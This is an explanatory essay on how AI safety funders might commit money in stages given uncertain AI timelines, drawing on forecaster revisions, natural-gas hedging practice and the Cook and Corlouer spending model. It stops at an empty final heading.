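# Committing AI safety money in stages when timelines are uncertain

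## AI timelines and the funder's problem

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, accident or the pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. Foundations and wealthy donors fund a large part of this work, AI companies fund some of it in-house, and several governments run their own institutes. All of them are planning for AI capable enough to change civilisation, but nobody knows when it will arrive. A funder who expects it in three years has reason to fund quite different work from one who expects it in twenty.

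### What a timeline is

Researchers call AI of that kind transformative AI. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord (Forethought, March 2026), sets the threshold at dramatic change in the world. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold to help planners, since most plans need to produce results before it and events will probably disrupt those that mature later. Two related terms describe a system's abilities without specifying its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

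A timeline is the time until such a threshold is reached. People often quote a single year, but a forecaster who accounts for uncertainty assigns a probability to each year. F(t) is the probability that the threshold has been reached by year t. The median is the year when F reaches 0.5. An 80% interval runs from the year when F reaches 0.1 to the year when it reaches 0.9, which leaves a one in five chance that the threshold is not reached within the interval.

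These distributions are lopsided. Arrival cannot come earlier than today, but a shortage of chips, a missing idea, a war or a treaty could each delay it by decades, so the curve rises quickly and then trails off in a long right tail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes his whole curve, and it has this shape. In the version that Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI that equals top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027, three years before the median, to some point after 2050, more than twenty years after it.

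Ord also divides the same curve into American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ended in January 2029 without the event and Kokotajlo had learned nothing else, the chance of arrival after January 2037 would rise from 24% to 33% (24 divided by the remaining 72). Years that pass without the event make late arrival more likely, so a funder cannot rule it out early on.

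### Forecasts at the end of 2026

People disagree about AI dates partly because they disagree about which milestone has to be reached. The most cited survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Their median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They add that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

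The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's April and May 2026 round set a different bar for AGI, which had to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. Lee compares this with the investor Nathan Benaich's October prediction of "AGI 2027", which nobody will be able to score because it doesn't define AGI.

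| Forecast | Date of the answers | What has to arrive | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | March 2026 | AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Researchers, in AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Years to centuries |
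| Panel, in Lee | April to May 2026 | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at limited cost | 2050 | Not given |

All four sets of answers predate November 2026, when several forecasters revised their timelines sharply. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo and his co-authors responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under the most aggressive settings of their own forecasting model, which was less than three months old, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027,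 meaning a system good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

That last milestone is essentially the one on Kokotajlo's curve in the table. In March he gave it 27% by 2028; eight months later the lowest figure in his team's range was 35%, for an earlier deadline. The new numbers rely heavily on one report about one company, and the team published in haste, warning that the modelling might contain errors. The team also assumed that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the odds have risen but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below even, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The possibility has also reached people outside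 specialist circles through the American federal technology press, where Croxton (2026) reported it in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

A funder should notice how often careful forecasters have changed their minds. Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines after 2023. In April 2026 he moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and in November he shortened his timelines again. A funder who rebuilt a whole budget around his latest median each time would have done so twice in 2026.

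### Which way forecasters have erred

Revisions of this kind matter more because recent errors have not cancelled out. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated AI progress. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well.

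Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the figure was $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

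Another case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs, and the median predictions were between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, models had reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened.

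*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The misses on Todd's list are also not independent of one another, because most depended on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, which it did.

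The forecasts Todd could score are mostly about test results and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Ord defines transformative AI by its effects on the world. The record is therefore a good reason to move survey dates for capabilities earlier, especially the 2047 figure, which uses three-year-old data, but a weaker reason to move the date of social transformation by the same amount.

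### Three scenarios

It is easier to plan around a few cases than a full probability curve. Short timelines mean arrival by the end of 2029, medium timelines by about 2035, and long timelines around 2045 or later. An arrival in 2040 falls between the last two, which is fine as long as planners treat the cases as points to prepare for, not as a list of every possible date. The likelihood of each case is a separate question from how much good money can do in it.

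If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects a world much like the present one, probably with the same American president, leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, he expects much to have changed. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, a burst investment bubble could have removed today's leading companies, unemployment could be in double digits, and laws that no legislature would pass now could have become popular. With long timelines, even more will have changed, and people who are now at school will be running some important institutions. Long timelines still have serious defenders, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045 when Ord wrote.

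### What safety money buys

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Some work directly on current models, for instance by building monitors that catch an AI agent breaking its instructions, while others do foundational research that may take many years to yield anything usable.

Evaluation measures what models can do and how they behave. Sarma and colleagues want much more of it done outside the AI companies. METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes already do some. Evaluation needs ongoing funding because the leading tests often saturate within two years, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

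Training covers student groups, fellowships, doctorates and help for people changing careers. Policy work includes drafting laws, advising officials, preparing international agreements and public campaigning. Computing power means processor time for experiments on large models, which a grantee can use within weeks but cannot reuse.

These purchases differ in lead time, the delay between funding work and its having an effect, and in how long the result stays useful. Student outreach has a long lead time. A second-year undergraduate who joins a safety group in 2027 might graduate in 2029 and finish a doctorate in 2034. If timelines are short, the money comes too late to matter. If they are medium, it buys about a year of a junior researcher's work, and if they are long, it may buy a research leader. A monitor built for the models of 2027, by contrast, can help within months, but by 2035 it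 may not fit any system still in use.

### Why one plan does not fit all three

The scenarios conflict most plainly because funders cannot spend the same dollar on both. Ord's arithmetic about books shows how much the choice depends on the forecast. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he sees roughly a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the possibility of early arrival reduces the project's expected value by about a fifth. Using the odds from Lifland and colleagues, with their white-collar milestone as the deadline, the loss by the end of 2027 alone is between a third and two thirds. The same reasoning applies, over longer periods, to founding a research field or training students.

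Other conflicts between planning for short and long timelines would remain even with unlimited money. American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China may help if the decisive years are close, but Ord thinks that by 2035 they may well have backfired by giving China a reason and thirteen years to build a strong chip industry of its own. Similarly, campaigners who tell the public that everything will be decided by 2027 may gain attention now but may have lost their credibility with officials by 2035.

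The conflict has limits. Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing for the harder scenarios often yields tools that are also useful in easier ones. An experienced evaluation team is a fair example, since it can keep writing new tests as models change. But paying its salaries still uses money that the funder might have needed for a later opportunity.

Planning only for the likeliest scenario does not solve the funder's problem. Even the most alarmed of these forecasters see at least a 35% chance that AI will not be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and a plan that depends entirely on that date would then fail. Waiting for certainty does not solve the problem either, because the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when only crude responses remain. Mowshowitz says a plan must not assume more time than 2027 allows and must have a fallback if 2027 passes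 without the crucial events.

A funder has to decide how much of the budget to commit now, how much to promise on conditions, such as agreed evidence appearing, and how much to hold uncommitted until more is known. Committing nearly everything now may leave nothing to spend if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, but a funder who holds most of the budget back may not have spent it if transformative AI arrives in 2028.

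## How commodity buyers layer purchases and what carries over to safety funding

Companies that supply homes with natural gas face a smaller version of the funder's problem. They know roughly how much gas their customers will burn next winter, but not what it will cost. A company that buys everything today may overpay, and one that waits may have to buy after a hurricane or in a cold spell, when the price has doubled. Many of them layer their purchases, which means they fix the price of some gas early and add to that amount at intervals. They pay the market price for the rest.

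### How a gas utility layers its purchases

The buyer starts by forecasting how much it will need. Suppose a utility expects its customers to use 300,000 units of gas next January. It then sets a hedge ratio, the share of that need whose price it will fix before delivery. At a ratio of 60%, it must fix the price of 180,000 units. It can do this months ahead because sellers will sign contracts today for January gas at a set price, called the forward price.

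Next the utility chooses its purchase dates. If it buys 60,000 units on each of three dates, at forward prices of $4, $7 and $5, it pays an average of $5.33 a unit. Had it bought everything on one date, it could have paid as little as $4 or as much as $7 a unit.

The other 120,000 units will cost whatever the market charges in January. If the January price is $9, the utility's overall cost is $6.80 a unit, and if it is $3, the overall cost is $4.40. Without hedging, the utility would have paid $9 or $3. The hedge ratio limits how much a January spike can raise the overall cost, while spacing out the purchases limits how much that cost depends on any one buying date.

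Utilities usually plan their gas purchases by volume. An investor who practises dollar-cost averaging spends equal sums instead, and at the same three prices would pay an average of $5.06 a unit, because the same money buys more at $4 than at $7. A foundation with a fixed endowment is closer to the investor, since it knows how much money it has but not how much safety work the world will need.

Cascade Natural Gas, which serves parts of Washington and Oregon, publishes its schedule. Its *2025 (WA) Integrated Resource Plan* (2025) gives the targets below, and the hedging plan in its *Appendix E Current & Alternative Resources* (2025) gives the starting levels.

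| Year of delivery | Hedged at the start of the buying season | Target for the end of the season | Ceiling if the market justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 45% | 50–60% | 75% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | 24% | 30–40% | 40% |
| November 2026 to October 2027 | 0% | 15–25% | 25% |

Every April the ladder moves forward a year, and a new third year starts at the bottom. If the targets stay the same, the hedge ratio for a given winter rises from zero to between 50% and 60% over three seasons. Cascade normally buys once a month but may buy earlier or later if its risk measures support the change. It must also meet a minimum that rises from 5% to 15% as delivery approaches.

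Cascade treats securing gas and fixing its price as separate decisions. It contracts for about 90% of the coming year's supply but fixes the price of only 50% to 60%. The price of the remaining contracted gas moves with the market.

Gas utilities normally leave a large share of their supply at market prices. *Winter Heating Season Performance* (Scott, 2026) reports the American Gas Association's survey of 33 utilities for the winter of 2023–24. Of the 32 that answered the hedging question, 22 (69%) had used financial instruments, hedging an average of 35% of their winter supply. If the other ten hedged nothing, the average across all 32 was about 24%. Nearly all the utilities also drew on physical reserves in underground storage, which provided about 20% of supply over the season and 28% during the January storms.

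### Four kinds of hedging decision

Cascade takes its definition of calendar-based buying from Mike Gettings, a consultant to utilities. In *A Prescription for Regulatory Agreements Regarding Energy Commodity Price Risk Mitigation*, Gettings (2008) sorts hedging decisions into four kinds, including these three. A programmatic purchase follows the calendar, regardless of the market. In a discretionary purchase, the buyer takes advantage of a price that meets a preset target. A defensive purchase adds protection when rising or more volatile prices threaten to push costs past an agreed limit.

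The fourth kind, the contingent decision, deals with the opposite danger, that the market falls after a utility has locked in a high price. Its customers would then pay too much, and the utility would look foolish. When that risk passes an agreed limit, the utility switches to options, which let it buy at a set price but don't oblige it to. It pays a premium for them, as it would for insurance, but can still benefit if gas becomes cheaper.

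Defensive and contingent decisions both need written, measurable limits. In one of Gettings's illustrations, a utility accepts a 10% rise in customers' bills and hedge losses of up to 3% of its cost of service, and budgets $3 million for options. A more cautious utility, with limits of 8% and 2%, has to budget $8 million.

Gettings also describes a company that bought gas without such limits. In 2005 it refused to fix its price at $7 because gas had cost $6 the month before. With no rule for responding to price changes, it held out until the price reached $12, could bear no more and locked in that price. The following year it was still paying $12, although the market price was much lower.

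Gettings simulated three strategies on market prices from 2002 to the start of 2008 to show what a rule could achieve. Two built up hedges by the calendar to fixed ratios of 36% and 72%. The third, a responsive strategy, combined all four kinds of decision and averaged 72%. The 36% strategy gave only modest protection when prices spiked in 2005 and 2006, but its costs fell with the market afterwards. The fixed 72% strategy protected the utility more in the spike but left it paying well above the market in the downturn. The responsive strategy did well in both periods, even after the cost of its options.

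The result is plausible, but it's weak evidence. Gettings was an executive at Pace, a firm that helped utilities run hedging programmes, and Pace ran the simulation. His method also involves testing many sets of rules against past prices, which can easily produce rules that suit the past. The period ends before the long fall in gas prices that began in 2008. The National Regulatory Research Institute, which serves American utility regulators, commented on drafts and urged regulators to read the paper, but did not endorse all of its arguments.

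### How Washington State turned against calendar-only hedging

That long fall in gas prices tested calendar buying in practice. Gas closed above $15 in January 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. New drilling methods then opened up shale deposits, whose share of American production rose from less than 5% in 2006 to 47% in 2013. From 2009, the price averaged less than $4. Most utilities in Washington State kept fixing the price of a large share of their gas as prices fell.

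Washington State's four regulated gas utilities lost a net $1.1 billion on their hedges between November 2002 and October 2012, across all the areas they served. The figure appears in the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *Policy and Interpretive Statement on Local Distribution Companies' Natural Gas Hedging Practices* (2017). Customers paid Washington's share of the loss through their bills. Falling prices do not explain the whole loss. The Columbian, a newspaper in the state, reported in 2013 that the attorney general's office had found a net loss of $60 million even for 2002 to 2007, when prices rose.

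The attorney general's office wanted a moratorium on new hedges, but the commission's staff found that the utilities had followed their own purchasing policies. In May 2013 the commission dismissed its complaints against the utilities and said it would hold a general inquiry into hedging, which it opened that October. Its staff and the attorney general's office hired Gettings to write a white paper, and the commission based its 2017 ruling on that paper.

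In that ruling, the commission said it preferred what it called risk-responsive hedging. It accepted that any hedging strategy will probably produce losses at times, just as most people who insure their houses never make a claim. It objected that the utilities had kept insuring against a price spike while the danger of one shrank. Each utility must file a plan every year, review how the last one performed, and record its reasons for changing course or staying on it. The commission did not prescribe a formula, but it warned that utilities that kept a static hedge ratio without justification were more likely to face challenges over unusually large losses.

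The commission was more confident than its evidence allowed. Participants in the inquiry expected benefits from the responsive approach, but they could not confirm that it would save money and expected it to cost more to run. A buyer who responds skilfully to changing risk can also still buy more protection than customers want. Ken Costello of the National Regulatory Research Institute, who had contributed to Gettings's 2008 paper, drew a different lesson from the industry's losses. In *Vertical Arrangements for Natural Gas Procurement by Utilities* (2016), he argued that they were a reason to hedge less, and that utilities should show that customers are willing to pay for stable prices.

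Cascade's history also shows how slowly a change of policy takes effect. By Cascade's account, it hedged up to 90% of its base supply in the early 2000s, cut the limit to 75% in 2007 and went down to about 30% as the market fell between 2008 and 2010. But a lower ratio applies only to new purchases, and contracts that a utility has already signed at high prices keep running. In 2013 the attorney general's office expected further losses from them. A foundation that has promised five-year grants is similarly bound by its earlier commitments if the evidence changes in year two.

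### The case against averaging in

Finance theorists objected to fixed schedules long before the Washington losses. Constantinides (1979), in *A Note on the Suboptimality of Dollar-Cost Averaging as an Investment Policy*, criticized the popular advice to invest equal amounts at regular intervals to avoid putting all one's money into shares at a bad moment. An investor on a fixed schedule ignores everything learned along the way. One who can adjust may still follow the schedule but also has other options, so committing to the schedule cannot be better and will usually be worse.

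Averaging can be a poor choice even for a buyer who learns nothing along the way. Suppose gas costs $5 today and is equally likely to cost $3 or $7 tomorrow. Buying everything today costs $5 for certain. Buying half today and half tomorrow costs either $4 or $6, which also averages $5. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, who weighs each outcome by its probability and by how much it matters, would buy everything today because splitting the purchase adds risk without lowering the expected cost.

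Pye (1971), in *Minimax Policies for Selling an Asset and Dollar Averaging*, showed that averaging can minimise an investor's maximum regret. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan would have achieved, given how events turned out. In the gas example, a buyer who takes everything today regrets $2 a unit if the price falls to $3, and one who waits regrets $2 if it rises to $7. Buying half on each day limits the regret to $1 either way, and any other split has a higher maximum. Pye proved this result for an investor who fixes the whole schedule in advance and faces price rises and falls of equal maximum size. He also proved that, among such schedules, averaging is never the best for a risk-averse investor who maximises expected utility.

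Equal tranches are right only when buying too little before a price rise is as bad as buying too much before a fall. Let U be the possible rise in price, D the possible fall and x the share bought today. The regret is (1 − x)U if the price rises and xD if it falls. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = U/(U + D). Gettings's example for 2002 was gas at $3 that might go up to $5 or down to $2, so U is $2, D is $1 and the buyer should buy two thirds today. The formula does not use the probability of a rise, which is useful when experts cannot agree on one, but it also means that a very unlikely rise counts as much as a likely one.

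Investing gradually can also be defended as a way to reduce risk. According to *Dollar-Cost Averaging*, an article from the Financial Planning Association, investing a lump sum has a higher expected return than investing gradually but also a wider spread of results, so cautious investors may reasonably prefer the gradual approach. This is a weak defence of the schedule itself, because an investor who wants less risk can keep a smaller, constant proportion of their money in shares from the start.

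People who buy on behalf of others have another reason to use a schedule. Gettings (2017), in *Regulation of Utility Hedging Practices*, observed that utilities keep their hedging simple because regulators can easily check whether they followed a simple plan. A utility that uses its judgement must explain the price, timing and quantity of each purchase. Gettings thinks this incentive contributes to bad hedging, and the Washington case supports him, because the utilities' compliance with their own policies helped end the investigation while customers bore the losses.

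Accountability still has some value for a safety funder, because a board that has approved a schedule in advance is less likely to empty the fund after an alarming month or freeze all grants after a quiet one. But the funder cannot defend its decisions only by saying that it followed the schedule. Under the 2017 ruling, a utility that keeps to its schedule must also explain why doing so still makes sense.

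### Testing the analogy

Each part of a utility's method has a rough counterpart in safety funding, and some fit much better than others.

| Gas purchasing | Nearest counterpart in safety funding | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of next winter's need | Safety work to complete before transformative AI | Poorly: both the amount and the date are unknown |
| Hedge ratio | Share of the budget already committed | Poorly: it counts money, not protection |
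| Programmatic purchase | Grant on a fixed date | Well |
| Discretionary purchase | Grant for an unusually good opportunity | Partly: no quoted price shows what is cheap |
| Defensive purchase | Money released early on agreed evidence | Well, if the money can still take effect in time |
| Contingent switch to options | Grant that the funder may stop or expand | Partly |
| Gas left at market price | Money left uncommitted | Partly: nobody guarantees supply at the last moment |

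A gas buyer can look up the forward price every day to see what protection costs and, by comparing it with the price of existing contracts, how much those contracts have gained or lost. Safety funders cannot buy a year of excellent alignment research for delivery in 2032 at a price quoted today. Forecasts of AI timelines are a poor substitute, since careful forecasters' medians range from 2030 to 2050 and nobody has to trade on them. The example of $4, $7 and $5 therefore does not carry over. Spreading grants over several years still protects a funder against hiring everyone in a year when good researchers are scarce, but nobody can calculate the saving.

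A bigger problem is that safety funders don't know their delivery date. Cascade can plan to hedge more than half of its gas before a particular winter because it knows when winter will come. Suppose a foundation with $100 million pays out $10 million at the start of each year from 2027 to 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, $70 million will be unspent. If the work also takes two years to have an effect, only the 2027 payment will have helped by then. If transformative AI instead arrives in 2045, the payments will have ended nine years earlier.

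Utilities also have little experience with horizons as long as a safety funder's. Costello reports that most of their hedging covers the next one or two years, and he dismisses their forecasts of gas prices ten to forty years out as practically meaningless for making decisions. American gas companies once signed fixed-price contracts lasting more than twenty years, but Costello writes that the high social costs of such rigid contracts were a major motive for restructuring the industry. The gas industry's experience therefore doesn't show that a multi-decade schedule would work for a safety funder who cares about 2045.

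A gas utility that sees danger in October can fix January's price the same afternoon, whereas a safety funder still has to find grantees, who then have to do the work. A defensive purchase is therefore useful in safety funding only if the warning precedes the event by more than this lead time. Eighteen months' warning leaves time to pay for monitors or computing power, but not to train doctoral students.

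A single gas utility buys too little to affect the price of gas much, and its contracts don't change the weather, but safety funders spend money to change what happens. Their grants are more like repairing a pipeline than insuring against its failure, so a funder must ask how much each grant lowers the chance of disaster. Some grants also pay for evaluations, which produce evidence that funders use to decide on later grants. Early spending on measurement is therefore more valuable to a funder than to a utility, which gets its prices from the market.

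The order of grants also matters, because early grants can make later ones more useful, whereas gas bought in April does not make gas bought in July more useful. A researcher whom a foundation trains in 2027 may supervise three others in 2031, and without her the foundation might have nothing good to fund that year. This is a reason to spend more in the early years than equal tranches would allow. But a funder who spends far beyond a field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can use well in a year, will pay for weak projects.

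The analogy fails most completely after the event that the buyer is hedging against. When gas prices spike, a utility's hedge gains value, which offsets the higher cost of gas. No contract would help a funder after an AI catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to pay out or nothing left to buy. Protection has to come from work completed beforehand. Shares in AI companies might gain value before then, but the funder would still have to sell them and spend the money in time.

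### The calendar tranche, the triggered tranche and the reserve

A utility's habits for committing money carry over to safety funding. A utility decides in advance how much to commit and by when, uses ranges instead of exact figures, writes down what would make it speed up, and records its reasons. None of this requires a forward price or a known delivery date. The hedge ratio carries over only as a record of how much has been committed, because a foundation that commits 60% of its money does not thereby remove 60% of the danger.

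A calendar tranche, adapted from the programmatic purchase, is money that the funder commits on fixed dates whatever the news. The Washington losses are a reason not to commit the whole budget this way. They are a weaker reason to avoid calendar tranches altogether, because a gas buyer who ignores the market is ignoring a good daily measure of risk, and safety funders have no comparable measure. Calendar tranches also suit work with a long lead time, such as training and foundational research, because the results will come too late if the funder waits for clear evidence before starting. The tranches need not be equal. If funding the work too late would be twice as bad as funding it too early, the regret formula puts two thirds of the money in the earlier of two payments.

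Defensive purchases become triggered tranches, which the funder releases early when agreed evidence appears. This answers Constantinides's objection because the funder can use new information without redesigning the whole budget whenever a forecaster changes his mind. Suppose a foundation had decided in June 2026 to release $10 million if METR found AI progress at a leading company running at twice its historical rate. It would have released the money in November, and its board could have shown that it set the test before the evidence appeared. Such evidence is less precise than a gas price, and one report about one company might be wrong. Triggered money should therefore go mainly to work that takes effect within months and would still be useful after a false alarm.

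A utility that fears being stuck with expensive contracts buys options. A funder can get some of the same flexibility by paying for a long project in stages and keeping the right to stop, which is valuable in itself. The funder can include this right in either kind of tranche without setting aside separate money for it.

The reserve is money the funder keeps uncommitted so that it can be used after more is known. It serves the same purpose as the gas a utility leaves at market price or keeps in storage. Like a discretionary purchase, it can also be used for unusually good opportunities. If timelines are long, it may be the only money left for problems nobody has thought of yet.

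When customers turn on their heating in January, a utility has to buy whatever gas it still needs, so it spends its uncommitted money without anyone having to decide when. Nothing forces a foundation to spend its reserve, and it can keep waiting for better information until the money is no longer of any use. The reserve therefore needs a written date on which the board must either spend part of it or record why it is still waiting.

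## How fast to spend when the arrival date is unknown

A funder who pays out in tranches still has to decide how large they should be. The earlier example, in which a foundation paid out $10 million a year from a $100 million fund, used a round number that wasn't calculated. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate a better one. They assumed that a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety, and searched for the amount to spend in each future year that would make AGI most likely to go well. Their tentative answer was at least 5% of capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders at the time were spending 3% at most.

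### The Cook and Corlouer model

The funder starts with a stock of money, M, which grows at a rate r. Each year some of it goes on research (a), some goes on influence (b) and the rest stays invested:

M′ = rM − a − b

The prime mark means the change per year. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the funder's say over how companies build AI, which can come from personal connections or from legislation. Spending adds to both stocks, but both also wear away. With the default values filled in, the equations are:

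R′ = a^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Research loses 3% of its value a year as methods go out of date, while influence loses half its value in under three years unless the funder keeps paying. The factor c shrinks as more groups compete to influence AI companies. Because of the term I^0.3, a funder who already has influence gains more of it for the same money.

The small exponents on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending multiplies research growth by only 1.23 (2^0.3), and the figure for influence is 1.15. By this rule, a funder who spends $20 million in each of five years gets about three times as much research as one who spends $100 million in a single year, leaving aside interest and decay. A gas utility has no such reason to spread its purchases, because they barely move the price.

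The next step combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, S. The chance of success if AGI arrives at that moment is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped: nearly flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. One more unit of preparedness adds almost three times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 10%. The best spending rate therefore depends on the size of the fund. A rich funder can quickly reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one may do better to save until it can get there.

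The funder wants to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and d is a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work pointless. The integral multiplies the chance of success at each possible date by the probability of that date and adds the results.

Suppose a slow spending plan has a 20% chance of success if AGI arrives in 2029, 40% in 2035 and 60% in 2045, and a fast plan has a 30%, 40% and 45% chance. If the three dates have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the slow plan has the higher overall chance of success, 38% compared with 37.5%, ignoring the discount. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, the fast plan's chance is higher, 36.25% compared with 35%.

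### The best rates

Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases. They defined difficulty mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table gives the average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain in U over spending a constant 4% a year. For two of the hard cases, their text gives more than one rate, so the table shows a range.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
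|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance in 2022) | 25% a year; gain 37.6% | 18% a year; gain 18.4% | 15% a year; gain 11.8% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% a year; gain 39.3% | 12% a year; gain 14.9% | 10% a year; gain 12.0% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% a year; gain 12.3% | 6–8% a year; gain 5.85% | 5–9% a year; gain 1.55% |

The gains are relative, so a 39.3% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. At every level of difficulty, the funder should spend faster when timelines are shorter. The effect of difficulty is less regular. The funder should spend fastest when the problem is hard and time is short, but gains much less from doing so than in the easier cases. Spending a constant 4% does almost as well as the best schedule if the problem is hard and arrival is distant.

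In the model, capital grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually, so a funder who spends 12% a year can still have a growing fund early on. The early growth rate includes new donors joining as well as investment returns. The best schedule is usually only 5% to 15% better than a simple rule of spending each year's growth and keeping the capital intact.

Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for spending rules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best rule was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that the number of random samples was small, but the result is a reason to doubt the more dramatic figures, since a constant 4%, the benchmark in the table, is within the best range for a funder who is unsure of almost everything. It still supports spending more than the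 2022 rate of 3%.

### A warning before arrival

The table covers the case where AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also tried what they call a fire alarm, a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money. With a short warning, the funder spends 10% of the remaining money over six months, and U is 36% higher than with no warning. With a long warning, the funder spends 20% over a year, and U is 56% higher. The funder spends at the same annual rate in both cases, so the longer warning helps by giving the funder more time to spend.

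The possibility of a warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so it is not a reason to hoard money for the final year. This is probably because a warning works like extra starting money, which also makes faster spending worthwhile by letting the funder reach the steep part of the curve. A large reserve would also buy little more research than a small one, because under the default values, doubling the research budget after the warning raises research growth by only about 3.5%.

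The percentages are unreliable because the model raises research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, which makes the comparison between the two periods depend on the units of money. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $200 million a year buys about a quarter as much research after the alarm as before, leaving aside the help from existing research. If it is measured in billions, the same sum buys about 1.5 times as much after the alarm as before. This error doesn't affect the nine main cases, which have no alarm. The model also assumes that the alarm is perfectly accurate, unlike any evidence a real funder will have.

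### What a better forecast is worth

In December 2022 Cook extended the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline, using a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. In Cook's summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast gains 40% by switching to the short one, and the opposite switch gains 20%. In a worked example in the same post, switching to the short forecast gains 20% and switching to the medium one gains 35%. Spending too slowly lowers U by 3.5 percentage points in that example, and spending too fast lowers it by 4.5. Near-certainty in the wrong forecast clearly lowers U substantially in this model, but it is unclear which mistake is worse.

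A funder gained little or nothing by recalculating the spending schedule when the probability they assigned to the short forecast moved by less than ten percentage points. Recalculating gained them very little even when that probability moved from 40% to 60%.

This is because small departures from the best schedule make little difference to the result. In the example of the slow and fast plans, a ten-point shift in probability changed which plan was better, but choosing the wrong one never lost more than 1.25 points.

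Funders have good reason not to revise their spending schedule after every new forecast. If a funder gives weight to several forecasters, a revision by one of them will seldom move its credence by more than a few percentage points. Recalculating each time would bring almost no benefit and would disrupt grantees who have hired staff. A board could instead decide in advance how far its credence must move, perhaps 20 points, before it reopens the schedule. The November 2026 revisions might well have met that threshold for a funder who had been confident of medium timelines.

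### The case for patience

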